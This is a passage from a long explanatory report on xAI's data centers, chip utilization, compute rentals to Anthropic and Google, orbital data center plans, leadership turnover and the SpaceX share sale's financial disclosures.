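The 300,000 chips already working in the first building come to 750,000 equivalents, and Colossus 1 brings the total to just over a million. If the coding lead was counting both sites, he was roughly right to tell recruits that xAI had a million. Musk's claim was about training, and he was careful to say that xAI had not quite reached that level.

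Outside estimates support the claim about speed. SemiAnalysis counted 119 chillers at Colossus 2 on 22 August 2025, less than six months after xAI bought the site. They provided about 200 megawatts of cooling, enough for roughly 110,000 GB200 chips. Oracle, Crusoe and OpenAI had needed 15 months to build as much. xAI saved time by starting with an existing warehouse, but it also worked quickly inside. Staff told the meeting that they had fitted out one hall, with about 850 miles of optical fiber, in under six weeks. Musk also quoted praise from Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, which is weaker evidence because xAI was a large Nvidia customer.

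Whether xAI led its rivals depends on what is counted. In 2025 Colossus 1 was the largest fully working cluster that could train a single model, excluding Google, which trains across several data centers. It drew about 300 megawatts, while OpenAI, Meta and Anthropic had sites of a gigawatt or more under construction. In September 2026, Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* still put xAI first among single sites, with Colossus 1's successor, Colossus 2, at 946 megawatts for its computing equipment. At SemiAnalysis's ratio of about 1.8 kilowatts per chip, that would run about 520,000 chips, close to the 550,000 Musk had promised.

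However, a company can have more computing power than xAI without having the largest site. A company with five 400-megawatt sites would have twice the capacity of Colossus 2 but would not come first in a ranking of individual sites.

### How well did xAI use its chips?

Chips spend much of their time waiting for data, for slower chips or for engineers to restart a failed job. Utilization measures how much of their theoretical speed goes into useful work. For training, developers usually calculate it as

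utilization = (6 × parameters × tokens per second) / (number of chips × top speed of each chip)

The 6 is an approximation, made up of about two calculations per parameter to make a prediction and four more to work out the adjustments. Training a model with 500 billion parameters therefore takes about 3 trillion calculations per token. A cluster of 100,000 H100s can do at most 100 million trillion calculations a second, enough for 33 million tokens. If it processes 3.7 million tokens a second, its utilization is 11%.

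In April 2026 Michael Nicolls, the SpaceX executive who had just become xAI's president, told staff in a memo that training performance was "embarrassingly low". Business Insider's *XAI reorganizes its engineering team ahead of SpaceX IPO* reported the memo and his plan to improve performance significantly within two months. The Information's *XAI Shows How Hard It Is to Use a Lot of GPUs at Once* put the figure at about 11% in recent weeks, citing a person who had seen it in an internal memo.

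No developer gets near 100% of its cluster's top speed. A researcher at a rival told The Information that most of xAI's competitors found it hard to pass 40%, but called 11% appallingly low. Wccftech's *xAI Is Reportedly Using Just 11% of Its 550,000 NVIDIA GPUs* gave 43% to 46% for Meta and Google. It also misread the 11% as meaning that xAI was using only about 60,000 of its chips. Every chip can be switched on and busy while the cluster as a whole runs at 11% of its top speed.

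The effect on training is similar, though. At 11% utilization, 500,000 chips do as much as 137,500 of the same chips at 40%. A rival running at 40% could have trained a model just as fast with little more than a quarter of xAI's hardware. This is the strongest known evidence against Musk's claim of a computing advantage.

The 11% figure covers only a few weeks of training, and it can dip when researchers stop to study their results. It doesn't cover inference, where the work is steadier. xAI also worked on its own training system in C, as a faster alternative to JAX. A post on X described the first version as almost finished and said it could speed up large training runs more than tenfold. Starting from 11%, a tenfold gain would exceed the chips' top speed, so either the largest runs had been below 11% or the estimate was too optimistic.

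### Renting Colossus to rivals

In February 2026, presenters were offering xAI's computing power to recruits. In May, SpaceX agreed to give Anthropic access to about 325,000 of xAI's chips for $1.25 billion a month, and a few weeks later it made a deal with Google for 110,000 at $920 million (Fortune, 2026). If xAI still had about 550,000 chips, the Anthropic deal alone covered almost 60% of them.

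Anthropic's contract was due to run until May 2029. Bloomberg's *Anthropic to Pay SpaceX Nearly $45 Billion for Computing Deal* (2026) put its total value at nearly $45 billion and noted that either side could leave with 90 days' notice. Google's full fee of $920 million a month started in October 2026 and runs through June 2029. Google described the chips as bridge capacity to meet demand for its Gemini Enterprise product, according to The Next Web's *Google will pay SpaceX $920 million a month for AI compute*. Techzine's *Google to pay SpaceX $920M every month for xAI compute* reported that Google could end the deal if SpaceX failed to supply the promised number of chips by 30 September.

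Google's fee comes to about $11 billion a year, more than three times what the whole AI segment, including Grok and X, brought in during 2025. According to SpaceX's amended filing, the segment had revenue of $3.2 billion that year and an operating loss of $6.4 billion.

Google also pays more than twice as much per chip, about $8,400 a month compared with Anthropic's $3,800. Newer chips probably account for much of the difference. If all of Google's chips are the latest kind and Anthropic's include the 200,000 older ones at Colossus 1, Google pays about $3,300 a month per H100 equivalent and Anthropic about $2,400.

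The business kept growing. Anthropic's share-sale prospectus, filed in November, disclosed agreements with SpaceX worth up to $120.5 billion through 2029. IT之家's *马斯克承认AI研发落后对手* (2026), relaying a New York Times report, put Anthropic's payments at about $3.1 billion a month once SpaceX delivers all the capacity, expected in December. Insider Monkey's *SpaceX Says a Mystery AI Customer Adds $1.11 Billion a Month* reported that another customer, which SpaceX did not name, would start paying on 1 December. Together the three customers would pay about $5.1 billion a month, or more than $61 billion a year.

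### Spare capacity or a good business?

The rentals began with capacity that xAI could not use well. SpaceX said in its filing that the Anthropic deal let it "monetize unused compute capacity", as quoted in Business Insider's *Anthropic Is Paying SpaceX $1.25 Billion a Month for AI Compute* (2026). Bloomberg found that SpaceX had trouble connecting Colossus 1 to its other data centers because of delays between sites and mismatched chips, according to Constantin's *SpaceX rented Colossus 1 to Anthropic* (2026).

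Both problems are serious in training, because the chips have to stay synchronized. A GB200 that shares the work equally with an H100 is idle more than half the time. Inference avoids most of this, because a small group of similar chips can process a request without the rest of the cluster. Tom Brown, who runs computing at Anthropic, said the company would use Colossus for inference. Colossus could therefore be worth more to Anthropic than to xAI.

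xAI had not given up on training. The filing said that it was training Grok 5 at Colossus 2, in a passage that the software developer Willison (2026) quoted on his blog. It also said SpaceX could take the rented capacity back for its own projects if necessary.

By the autumn, xAI no longer had unused chips, and its own engineers were competing with paying customers for them. According to the New York Times report, Musk made some engineers justify their chip use every week in a group chat, and warned that anyone who wasted chips while the company was behind could be fired. Such rules would be unnecessary if xAI had chips to spare. In August he briefly renamed the chat "Sell compute because we can't compete".

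*Musk Admits SpaceX Is Falling Behind in AI* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Musk also told staff that the money each chip earned mattered most, not its benchmark scores. The rentals are excellent by that standard. If a new chip costs $80,000, including its share of the building, cables and cooling, Google's fee would cover that in less than ten months, not counting electricity and staff.

The main risk is that customers leave. From 2027, Google can end its contract with 90 days' notice (Kowalski, 2026, *Musk Says Google Wants More SpaceX Compute*). If it gave notice at the start of January, it would have paid the full fee for about six months, or $50,000 per chip, and SpaceX would need another customer to recover the other $30,000. Anthropic can leave on similar terms after minimum periods that end in January and March.

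Whether Anthropic wants to stay is in dispute. Schock (2026), in *Musk: Google soll mehr SpaceX-Rechenleistung wollen*, relayed a claim that Anthropic had told analysts it would not extend the arrangement beyond mid-2027. Musk replied that Anthropic wanted considerably more computing capacity and that Google had also expressed interest in more. Neither customer has publicly confirmed this, and Musk has an obvious interest in making these claims.

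SpaceX's AI segment invested $12.7 billion in 2025 and $7.7 billion in the first quarter of 2026. SpaceX reported $18 billion of capital spending in its first results as a listed company, according to SiliconANGLE's *SpaceX stock falls 8% as first earnings beat is overshadowed* (2026). SpaceX would still own the buildings if AI companies needed fewer chips in 2028.

The rentals also help xAI's competitors, a drawback that does not appear in the accounts. Kitson (2026), in *Musk turns to selling rivals compute as AI efforts stagnate*, called it a paradox that Musk's AI business earns its money by supporting the competitors it wants to beat. Each chip that runs Claude helps Anthropic keep customers whom Grok might have won, although a chip that xAI ran at 11% was doing little for Grok anyway. The rentals were therefore a sensible use of chips that xAI could not use well, and later a good business,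 but they are poor evidence that xAI had an advantage in building AI.

### The gas turbines

xAI's speed depended partly on making its own electricity. A large new connection to the grid can take years, so the company brought in gas turbines, which it could install much faster. Turbines also emit pollutants that damage the lungs.

Environmental groups said that xAI was running turbines at the first site without the necessary permits. Volunteers flew over the site with a thermal camera in 2025 and saw at least 33 turbines generating heat. The county health department granted an air permit that July. In April 2026 the NAACP and other civil rights groups sued xAI over Colossus 2, alleging that the site lacked permits required by the Clean Air Act. In July Reuters reported that Colossus 2 had 59 turbines whose potential emissions were far above the level that requires a federal permit. Many nearby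 residents are Black, and their communities already have high rates of lung disease.

If the groups win, part of xAI's lead in construction time will have come from skipping a step that other builders have to take.

### Data centers in orbit

Musk's long-term answer to the shortage of electricity was to put data centers in orbit. He told the meeting that SpaceX would launch 100 to 200 gigawatts of them a year, and that he saw a path to a terawatt, or 1,000 gigawatts, a year.

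The world's data centers used about 485 terawatt-hours of electricity in 2025, according to the International Energy Agency, or an average of about 55 gigawatts. Musk was therefore proposing to add two to four times that much every year.

SpaceX argues in its filing that a solar panel in space can produce more than five times as much energy as one of the same size on the ground, because night, clouds and the atmosphere don't reduce its sunlight. The satellites would fly in a sun-synchronous orbit, which can keep them in almost constant sunlight, and Starlink would connect them to users. SpaceX plans to use them for work such as inference, which suits separate satellites for the same reason it suited Colossus 1.

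The filing also argues that electricity generation on Earth cannot grow fast enough to meet demand. US generation barely grew between 2008 and 2023, and has since grown by less than 3% a year. American power stations produce about 500 gigawatts on average, so 3% growth would add 15 gigawatts a year for all new uses combined. This is the best argument for the plan, because it holds even if orbit is expensive, as long as companies can't get enough power on Earth at any reasonable price.

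### Heat, launch costs and repairs

A data center on the ground gets rid of heat with air or water. In a vacuum a satellite can only radiate it away, and the amount depends on the area and temperature of its radiators:

heat radiated = emissivity × 5.67 × 10⁻⁸ × area × temperature⁴

The temperature is in kelvins, and emissivity is about 0.9 for a good radiator. At 57°C, or 330 kelvins, each square meter of radiator gives off about 600 watts per side. A chip that uses 1.8 kilowatts with its supporting equipment would need about 1.5 square meters of two-sided radiator, and somewhat more to allow for heat from the Sun and the Earth. The chip would also need about 6 square meters of solar panel. Cooling in orbit is possible, and the radiators would be smaller than the solar panels, but SpaceX has to launch all of this equipment.

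The weight is a bigger obstacle. Suppose SpaceX can build satellites that weigh 10 kilograms for each kilowatt of computing, which would be very light. A hundred gigawatts would then weigh a million metric tons. By March 2026 SpaceX had launched about 7,400 tons in total. Starship, its new rocket, is meant to carry 100 tons at a time, so SpaceX would need 10,000 flights a year, or 27 a day. According to the filing, Starship is expected to fly several times a day, and a later version is expected to carry twice as much. Even with the larger payload, SpaceX would need about 14 flights a day to reach the lower end of Musk's range.

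At that weight, one chip and its equipment come to 18 kilograms. Running the same chip on Earth for five years would use about $6,300 of electricity at 8 cents per kilowatt-hour. For the savings from free sunlight to cover the launch, the launch price has to fall below about $350 a kilogram.

| Launch price per kilogram | Cost per chip |
|---|---|
| $18,500 (historical average) | $333,000 |
| $2,700 (first Falcon 9, 2010) | $48,600 |
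| $185 (SpaceX's aim for Starship) | $3,330 |

The plan therefore works only if Starship comes close to its target of cutting launch costs by at least 99% from the historical average. Even then, the saving of about $3,000 per chip is small compared with the chip's price, and SpaceX would have to pay for the satellite from it.

A better rocket would help less with repairs. Technicians in Memphis can replace a broken chip the same day, but they can't replace one on a satellite. If each chip fails at random, after five years on average, 37% of them will still be working after five years. Over that period, the satellites would do 63% as much computing as the same number of chips in a data center where technicians promptly replace any that fail.

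Radiation adds to the failures. The Next Web explained that it can flip individual bits in a calculation or permanently damage a circuit. Chips hardened against it are several generations behind commercial ones. Running three copies of each calculation and taking the majority answer catches the flipped bits, but it triples the hardware needed.

SpaceX's reply rests mostly on the number of satellites. The filing describes potentially millions, so losing one would hardly matter. Musk told SpaceX employees that an AI satellite is "actually much simpler than a Starlink satellite" and that the current design uses Nvidia's Rubin chips, which are commercial products. An occasional wrong bit may be tolerable in a chatbot's answer, but less so in a company's accounts. In one small precedent, the start-up Starcloud put an Nvidia H100 into orbit in November 2025.

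SpaceX was more cautious with investors. Its filing warned that the orbital and lunar projects rely on unproven technologies and "may not achieve commercial viability", according to Reuters' *SpaceX says unproven AI space data centers may not be commercially viable* (2026). Companies have to list such risks, partly to protect themselves from lawsuits, so the warning does not mean that SpaceX expects them to fail.

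SpaceX expects to launch its first AI satellites in 2028 at the earliest. In February 2026 Musk estimated that orbit would be the cheapest place for AI computing within two to three years, which would leave about a year after the first launch for orbital computing to become cheaper than computing on Earth. Starship had made twelve test flights by May but had not started delivering payloads, which SpaceX expected it to do later in the year. In November SpaceX announced plans to spend $74 billion on data centers in Arizona and Texas, so it is not relying on orbit for the next few years.

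### A factory on the Moon

Musk wanted to go beyond a terawatt a year by building AI satellites in factories on the Moon and launching them with a mass driver, a track that accelerates its load with electromagnets. According to the transcript, he promised that this would be several orders of magnitude greater, at "a thousand gigawatts or more per year". But a thousand gigawatts is one terawatt, which is what he hoped to launch from Earth each year, so he may have misspoken.

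The physics of the launcher is sound. An object has to reach about 2.4 kilometers a second to escape the Moon, compared with 11.2 from Earth, and there is no air to slow it down. The energy needed is 0.8 kilowatt-hours per kilogram, a few cents' worth of electricity. The length of the track follows from the acceleration:

length = speed² / (2 × acceleration)

On a track three kilometers long, a satellite would experience almost 100 times the Earth's gravity, and its folded solar panels and radiators would have to survive that. Keeping it to three times the Earth's gravity would require a track almost 100 kilometers long.

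The factory would be much harder to build than the track. Lunar soil contains silicon and aluminum, which SpaceX could in principle turn into solar panels and frames, but advanced chips require some of the most complex factories on Earth and supplies from many countries. SpaceX would probably have to send chips from Earth for a long time, even if it made everything else on the Moon.

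## How long did the four divisions last?

The four divisions lasted about two months. By the end of March 2026, three of their four heads had left, along with every other co-founder. In April, a new president from SpaceX's Starlink business divided the engineers differently, and parts of the company kept changing hands for the rest of the year.

Musk's new leaders had little time in their roles. On 27 February, The Information updated its organization chart of SpaceX and xAI to note that Guodong Zhang and Toby Pohlen had taken on bigger roles, but Pohlen had probably left by then.

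### The March review

In March Musk sent managers from SpaceX and Tesla to examine xAI's work. These "fixers" dismissed several employees whose work they judged inadequate, according to a Financial Times report relayed in *Musk ousts more xAI founders as AI coding effort falters, FT reports* (Babu, 2026). Musk was particularly dissatisfied with the coding product. Il Sole 24 Ore's *Musk orders new cuts in xAI after coding failure* reports that the managers concentrated on the quality of the data used to train the models, because poor data seemed to be one reason for the delay.

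Poor data can do a lot of damage in coding. Suppose a model makes 1,000 attempts at programming tasks and gets 300 right, and the developer rewards every attempt that passes an automated test. If the test also passes 10% of the 700 wrong answers, 70 of the 370 rewarded attempts (19%) are wrong, and the model learns from those too. If the test passes only 1% of the wrong answers, the share falls to about 2%.

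Musk's complaint about the product was justified. Zihang Dai, a co-founder who worked on it, had publicly acknowledged that xAI was behind in coding, Digital Today reported. Some xAI staff preferred Anthropic's Claude to Grok for writing code, according to Bloomberg's *Musk Makes $60 Billion Gamble After xAI Slips Behind in Coding* (2026).

It is less clear that Musk blamed the right person. The Financial Times reported that he held Zhang responsible for the coding problems and took away Zhang's main duties. But Zhang headed Imagine, and Manuel Kroiss had been given the coding division in February. Later descriptions of their jobs conflict. Kay (2026), in *The cofounder shakeup at xAI is vintage Elon Musk*, wrote that Zhang led both coding and Imagine, while Business Insider named Kroiss as the leader of coding a few days later. Separate divisions are meant partly to make clear who is responsible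 for each product, but a month after the meeting this was still uncertain for coding, one of xAI's highest priorities.

On 12 March Musk wrote on X that xAI was "not built right first time around" and that he was rebuilding it. Bloomberg's *Musk Pledges to Rebuild xAI as Another Co-Founder Departs* (2026) reported that Zhang announced his exit that day and that Haotian Liu, who had worked closely with him, had also left. The same day, xAI hired Andrew Milich and Jason Ginsberg from Cursor, which SpaceX later bought.

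### The last co-founders

Some accounts have Ross Nordeen as the only co-founder left after Zhang's exit. In fact Kroiss was still there too, since the Financial Times named both men as the remaining co-founders on 13 March. TechCrunch's *Elon Musk’s last co-founder reportedly leaves xAI* (2026) supplies the dates for the final two exits, which gives this order:

- **Zihang Dai** left in the week of 9 March.
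- **Guodong Zhang** announced his departure on Thursday 12 March.
- **Manuel Kroiss** had told people he was leaving by Wednesday 25 March, when Business Insider reported it.
- **Ross Nordeen** left on Friday 27 March.

Asia Business Daily's *All 11 xAI Co-Founders Leave Company After Three Years* dated the news about Nordeen to 29 March, but TechCrunch had published it by 28 March.

xAI had lost three co-founders before 2026. It lost the other eight in less than three months.

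Nordeen's exit surprised people inside the company more than some of the others. He had come from Tesla and helped Musk take over Twitter in 2022. A former colleague described him to Kay as "Musk's handler" and had expected him to "go down with the ship". Instead, he abruptly lost access to xAI's systems and disappeared from Musk's group chat with hundreds of engineers. He later posted "Touching some grass" with a photo of a hiking trail.

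Asia Business Daily wrote that Nordeen had resigned. The sudden loss of access looks more like a dismissal, but companies often revoke access when people resign too.

After these exits, Musk sometimes had dozens of people reporting directly to him, according to Business Insider, though he had argued in February that a company of several hundred people needs more structure than that. If he spent 20 hours a week on xAI and had 40 direct reports, he could give each an average of half an hour a week.

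### Nicolls's new structure

Michael Nicolls, a senior vice president at SpaceX who ran Starlink, became xAI's president in April. In a memo to staff, he said the company was "clearly behind" its competitors, criticized its use of its chips, and announced new teams, effective immediately.

| Team | Lead | Background |
|---|---|---|
| Pre-training | Devendra Chaplot | Facebook and Thinking Machines; joined xAI in March |
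| Model factory and tooling | Aman Madaan | Head of the Grok division since February |
| Post-training and reinforcement learning | Aditya Gupta | Not reported |
| Post-training for Grok Code | Beibin Li | Microsoft and Meta |
| Video and image training | Xuhui Jia and Yukun Zhu | Jia came from Google DeepMind |
| Products | Andrew Milich and Jason Ginsberg | Cursor; joined xAI in March |
| Physical infrastructure | Jake Palmer | Not reported |
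| Computing infrastructure | Daniel Dueri | Director of software engineering at SpaceX |
| Data | Matt Monson | Director of Starlink software at SpaceX |

Pre-training is the long first stage of training, and post-training covers the later rounds that prepare a model for particular uses. Madaan's team was responsible for the software and data systems used in both stages.

The February plan grouped engineers mostly by product, while Nicolls grouped them mostly by stage of work. For example, xAI might want Grok to give better spoken answers to medical questions. Under the February plan, Madaan ran both the model and the voice product, though he relied on shared teams for data and software. Under Nicolls, three teams would have to agree on priorities. Monson's team would supply the examples, Gupta's would train the model on them, and Milich and Ginsberg's would put the result into the voice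 product.

In return, an improvement in pre-training would reach every product built on the same model, and specialists would no longer be scattered among divisions. This suited xAI, whose main weakness was the quality of its models. But coding kept its own post-training team and Imagine kept its own training leads, so some of the old divisional structure remained.

| February division | Its head | What happened to the division |
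|---|---|---|
| Grok | Aman Madaan moved to model factory and tooling | Training went to Chaplot and Gupta, and the products to Milich and Ginsberg |
| Coding | Manuel Kroiss left in late March | Li took over post-training for Grok Code |
| Imagine | Guodong Zhang left on 12 March | Jia and Zhu took over training, and Milich and Ginsberg the product |
| Macrohard | Toby Pohlen left after 16 days | It had no team of its own in the April structure and had become a joint project with Tesla |

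Madaan was the only one of the four division heads in the new structure. The other three had lasted 16, 30 and about 43 days after the all-hands meeting.

Such frequent changes take up a lot of working time. If a new head needs a month to learn what a team is doing and is replaced every two months, the team spends half its time under someone who is still learning. If each head stays two years, that falls to about 4% of the time. Three of the eleven people Nicolls named had joined the month before, so xAI lost time this way again in April.

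The finance chief, Anthony Armstrong, also left that month, after about six months in the job. Reuters' *CFO Anthony Armstrong leaves xAI, the Information reports* (2026) relays The Information's account, which described his departure as part of a broader wave of senior exits. The merger may explain his exit better than any quarrel, because he had been reporting to SpaceX's finance chief, Bret Johnsen, and the combined company had less need for two. xAI also dismissed several recruiters that month, according to Business Insider, which is surprising because it had just begun to contact rejected applicants again.

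### The end of xAI as a separate company

The Information's organization chart, updated on 7 May, listed Nicolls as the person in charge of xAI and no co-founder except Musk. xAI laid off about ten more people that month and reorganized the Grok team again. Musk also announced that xAI would no longer be a separate company, and that Grok and X would become SpaceX's AI division.

This changed the company's name and management more than its ownership, because SpaceX had owned all of xAI since February and kept it as a subsidiary. The company's account on X announced the name SpaceXAI in July (Moon, 2026, *xAI is now officially known as SpaceXAI*).

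In response to President Donald Trump's call for people to use the term "Super Intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence", Musk said on 4 October that SpaceXAI would become SpaceXSI, according to Chu (2026) in *Elon Musk rebrands SpaceXAI following Trump directive*. The company's X account changed to the new name six days later.

Meanwhile, SpaceX managers took over more of the work. In June, Jack Garabedian, a Starlink engineer, replaced Diego Pasini as head of the human data team, the experts who help train Grok. The post was important because Musk had put so much weight on the experts' approval. Bloomberg's *Musk’s xAI Taps Starlink Staffer to Run Grok Training Team* (2026) described Pasini as a college-aged engineer who had been at xAI for a year and a half.

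Musk then replaced several leaders of the data center team with executives from the rocket and satellite businesses, even though the data centers had delivered what he promised more clearly than any other part of xAI. The Information's *SpaceX Shakes Up Data Center Leadership After Aggressive Build-Out* reported that the changes followed concerns about civil engineering. Fóri (2026) wrote in *SpaceX* on 2 September that the reshuffle was meant to fix technical problems and improve reliability.

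By December 2026 the company's senior executives were Nicolls, who was still president, and Michael Truell of Cursor, who was chief product officer. Neither had worked at xAI when Musk announced the four divisions.

### Musk's method, or a loss of needed people?

Musk defended the rebuilding by saying that Tesla had gone through the same thing. Tesla's co-founder and first chief executive, Martin Eberhard, was forced out, and another co-founder, Marc Tarpenning, followed him. Tesla then had two more chief executives before Musk took the job in 2008 and eventually turned it into the world's most valuable car company. An engineer who worked there around the time of its 2010 share sale told Kay that Musk came by every week, asked people to explain their work, and got rid of anyone he thought was "full of shit."

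xAI's staff gave the Financial Times a different explanation for the company's troubles. They complained that the upheaval was hurting morale and keeping xAI from reaching its potential. Researchers were leaving because they were burned out by Musk's demands or had better offers elsewhere.

Tesla is weak support for Musk's case. A company can succeed despite losing its founders, and no one can know how Tesla would have done if they had stayed. Tesla's turnover also was not confined to one period of rebuilding. The Information reported that executives were still leaving in the same week of February 2026 that Tony Wu and Jimmy Ba left xAI. The Next Web's *Elon Musk is tearing xAI down to build it back up. Again* offered two other precedents, Tesla's near-insolvency around the launch of its Model 3 car and SpaceX's three failed rockets before its first success. But there the companies were recovering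 from financial and technical trouble, which is a different problem from replacing an entire founding team.

Kay pointed out that Tesla also had few competitors in electric cars, whereas xAI was in a crowded market. Losing two months to a reorganization delays a company's product by two months, but a company with close rivals also falls further behind them. If xAI was six months behind OpenAI and lost two months, for example, it would be eight months behind.

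The Next Web's *All 11 xAI co-founders have now reportedly left Elon Musk’s AI company* (2026) argued that Musk's methods work well in hardware engineering but less well in research, where the best people have many other offers and little patience for instability. This is plausible, although good rocket engineers can find other jobs too. Research may also be harder for a manager to judge. A test shows whether a rocket engine works, but it may take months and thousands of chips to find out whether a research idea is good, so a manager who visits every week could easily dismiss someone whose idea was about to work.

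The two explanations lead to different predictions. If rebuilding works as Musk says, xAI's products should have improved under the new people, and the rebuilding should have ended. If upheaval was the problem, the company should have kept losing people it wanted to keep, and projects that lost their leaders should have fallen short of their goals.

The prediction of better products held for a while. Grok nearly caught up with the leading models in August, months after the last co-founder had left. This counts against The Next Web's claim in March that no amount of capital could rebuild a research culture once its creators had gone. But Grok had fallen back by late October, and the new management shares the credit for the summer's improvement with Cursor.

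The effort to end the rebuilding mostly failed. Musk changed the leadership of the human data team in June and the data center team by early September, and in November the company laid off most of the people working on Imagine. The company's top leadership has been more stable. By early December, Nicolls had been president for about eight months, far longer than any head of the four February divisions lasted in that role.

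xAI continued to lose people after the SpaceX purchase, including dozens of Grok researchers and engineers, although the company had dismissed some of them. It also had to offer some previously rejected applicants better terms than before, which suggests that it could not easily replace those who left.

The staff's explanation fits the co-founders less well. Musk took away Zhang's main duties before Zhang left, and Kay reported that Wu's and Ba's roles had also been narrowed. These three may have left more because Musk no longer wanted them in charge than because they were tired of the upheaval. Paul Nary, an expert on mergers at the University of Pennsylvania, told Kay that the senior AI researchers were probably the most valuable part of xAI. If he is right, sidelining them hurt xAI even if Musk did it deliberately.

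Macrohard is the best example of a project falling short, because it stalled while its leaders and engineers were leaving. Coding is more complicated. It missed its May deadline after Kroiss and Zhang left, but it was already behind while they were there, and it nearly caught up with its rivals in the summer without them. Imagine kept releasing new models for months after Zhang left, and its biggest loss of staff didn't come until November.

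Coding recovered with the help of Cursor's people and data. SpaceX bought no comparable company for Macrohard, which went largely to Tesla. Musk's method therefore seems to have worked best where he could bring in an experienced outside team, and its success there depended as much on SpaceX's money as on his judgment of who should leave.

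## What did the reorganization mean for the SpaceX share sale?

Musk was rebuilding xAI while SpaceX prepared for the largest initial public offering (first sale of shares to the public) in history. SpaceX filed its S-1 confidentially on 1 April 2026, according to Axios' *Elon Musk's SpaceX IPO filing is out* (2026). It published the document on 20 May and listed on Nasdaq on 12 June at a valuation of about $1.77 trillion. The staff losses at xAI did not visibly lower the valuation, although investors had other reasons to worry about the AI business.

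### Was the sale a reason to reorganize?

Musk said he was reorganizing xAI because it had grown. The link to the share sale came from reporters. RTÉ described the overhaul as coming "ahead of" the offering but quoted nobody who called the offering a cause. Musk's explanation does not rule out the offering as a cause, because US law restricts how a company can promote its shares before it files.

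A simpler AI business would have been easier to sell to investors. SpaceX's investors knew rockets and satellites, but now had to judge a chatbot, a voice assistant, a video generator, a coding model, an agent project and a social network. Four divisions, each with a named head, would let them compare Grok with ChatGPT or the coding model with Cursor, and see who was responsible if a product fell behind.

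SpaceX presented its AI business as computing infrastructure, the Grok model, and applications for consumers and companies, rather than as the four divisions. By then Michael Nicolls had already replaced the February structure. If Musk had designed that structure for investors, he would have had good reason to keep it for another two months.

SpaceX told investors that the changes were part of absorbing xAI. It said it had needed to install managers, a structure and controls suited to a larger company, and that many of these steps were "not yet complete". It also called the restructuring "consistent with the maturation process" of fast-growing AI businesses, a much milder description than Musk's admission in March that xAI had to be rebuilt.

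### Why the departures were awkward

On 11 February Nolan wrote that the departures could complicate the share sale and "spook potential investors". This was her own inference, but it was reasonable. People who buy shares in a loss-making business are paying for profits it may earn years later, and an AI company's future profits depend partly on a small number of researchers. Buyers might also suspect that the people leaving knew of problems that had not been disclosed.

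The finance chief also left at a bad time, in the same month as the confidential filing. SpaceX told investors that it had not yet fully documented or tested its internal financial controls, so it could not rule out a serious weakness in them.

SpaceX said in its S-1 risk warnings that the tight labor market had already hurt its ability to recruit, particularly for the AI business, and that "continued turnover" could damage morale. None of its key employees had a fixed-term contract.

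SpaceX also called itself "highly dependent" on Musk, who has several other companies to run, and said it had no insurance on his life. Anyone who bought shares would be relying on his judgment about whom to keep, with little power to change how he handled xAI. Shares of his class carry ten votes each, compared with one for those on sale to the public, and only holders of his class can remove him. Shareholders can sue directors on the company's behalf only if they together own at least 3% of it, or about $53 billion of shares at the listing valuation.

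### What the accounts showed

The S-1 gave the public its first detailed look at the cost of Musk's AI business. The figures below come from the amended version of 1 June, and all include X.

| Period | Revenue | Operating loss | Loss per dollar of revenue | Capital spending |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | $3.0 billion | $4.0 billion | $1.34 | $0.5 billion |
| 2024 | $2.6 billion | $1.6 billion | $0.60 | $5.6 billion |
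| 2025 | $3.2 billion | $6.4 billion | $1.99 | $12.7 billion |
| January to March 2026 | $0.8 billion | $2.5 billion | $3.02 | $7.7 billion |

The 2023 loss is misleading because $3.8 billion of it was a write-down, mainly of the Twitter brand after Musk renamed the network X. The later losses came from running and expanding the business, which spent about $3 for every dollar it took in during 2025 and about $4 in early 2026.

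Via Satellite's *SpaceX’s IPO Filing Gives First Look Into Company’s Financials* (2026) reported that SpaceX had revenue of $18.7 billion and a net loss of $4.9 billion in 2025. The AI business brought in 17% of that revenue but took 61% of capital spending that year and 76% in the first quarter of 2026. Without the AI business, SpaceX would have made an operating profit of about $3.8 billion in 2025 instead of a loss of $2.6 billion. Fortune (2026) called Starlink, which made a profit of $1.2 billion in the first quarter, the company's "primary financial engine".

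More than half of the AI loss in 2025 came from $3.6 billion in depreciation and amortization, which spread the cost of equipment and other assets over the years a company uses them. If SpaceX spreads the $7.7 billion it invested in the first quarter over five years, that investment will add about $1.5 billion a year to its costs. Losses could therefore keep growing even if SpaceX stopped buying chips.

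Chips, data centers and rented computing added $3.1 billion to AI research costs in 2025, while pay and related overheads added less than $0.8 billion. The departures in early 2026 therefore can't have reduced the losses much.

According to SpaceX, substantially all of the "AI segment" revenue in 2023 and 2024 came from advertising, subscriptions and data licensing on X. An investor who looked only at the segment's name could easily have mistaken X's sales for income from Grok.

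### Why SpaceX could not easily wait

Delaying the sale would have given xAI time to settle after the reorganization, but SpaceX was using up its cash. Its cash balance fell from $24.75 billion to $15.85 billion in the first three months of 2026, according to Morningstar's *SpaceX's IPO filing*. At that rate, the cash would have run out in early September. SpaceX could have borrowed more, but it already had $29.1 billion of debt.

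Bloomberg's *SpaceX IPO Requires a Leap of Faith in AI, Musk and Mars* (2026) linked the growing losses and debt partly to the purchase of a "cash-hungry startup". Some SpaceX investors criticized the acquisitions of xAI and X as bailouts of money-losing businesses, as Broadband Breakfast's *SpaceX, Ready to Go Public in Massive IPO, Reveals That Starlink Is Paying the Bills* reported. The loss of the co-founders made this criticism harder to answer, because SpaceX had paid $250 billion for a company whose founding team was gone within two months.

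### How SpaceX described the products

SpaceX gave the four February product areas very different amounts of attention.

**Grok** received the most. SpaceX called it one of the world's most advanced models and said it had reached the top level on GPQA Diamond, a test of scientific reasoning, sooner after its first release than rivals had. This claim has the same weakness as Musk's February argument about xAI's age. SpaceX said that 117 million people used Grok's AI features in March 2026, up from 89 million in December. The count includes anyone who used them at least once in 30 days, on X or in Grok itself. Grok had 1.9 million subscribers, so fewer than 2% of these users were paying for it directly. SpaceX also warned that downloads of the Grok app and activity on it sometimes fell.

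SpaceX discussed **coding** mainly in terms of the partnership with Cursor and the training data it would provide. SpaceX also said that if it gave up its option to buy Cursor, it would owe the company a $1.5 billion termination fee and $8.5 billion for services. If it bought Cursor, it would not have to pay that $10 billion on top of the purchase price.

SpaceX defined Imagine in one line as an image and video generator, and discussed it at greater length among the risks. It acknowledged that Imagine's "Spicy" mode increased the danger of explicit and nonconsensual images, and disclosed investigations and proposed class actions over such images.

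SpaceX said it and Tesla were developing Macrohard, a platform that would "create a fully AI-operated software company". Elsewhere in the document, it said the project was in the "very early stages" and that the partners had not settled the financial terms or who would own the technology. Business Insider had reported two months earlier that xAI's own version had stalled. An investor who read only the product description would have greatly overestimated the project's progress.

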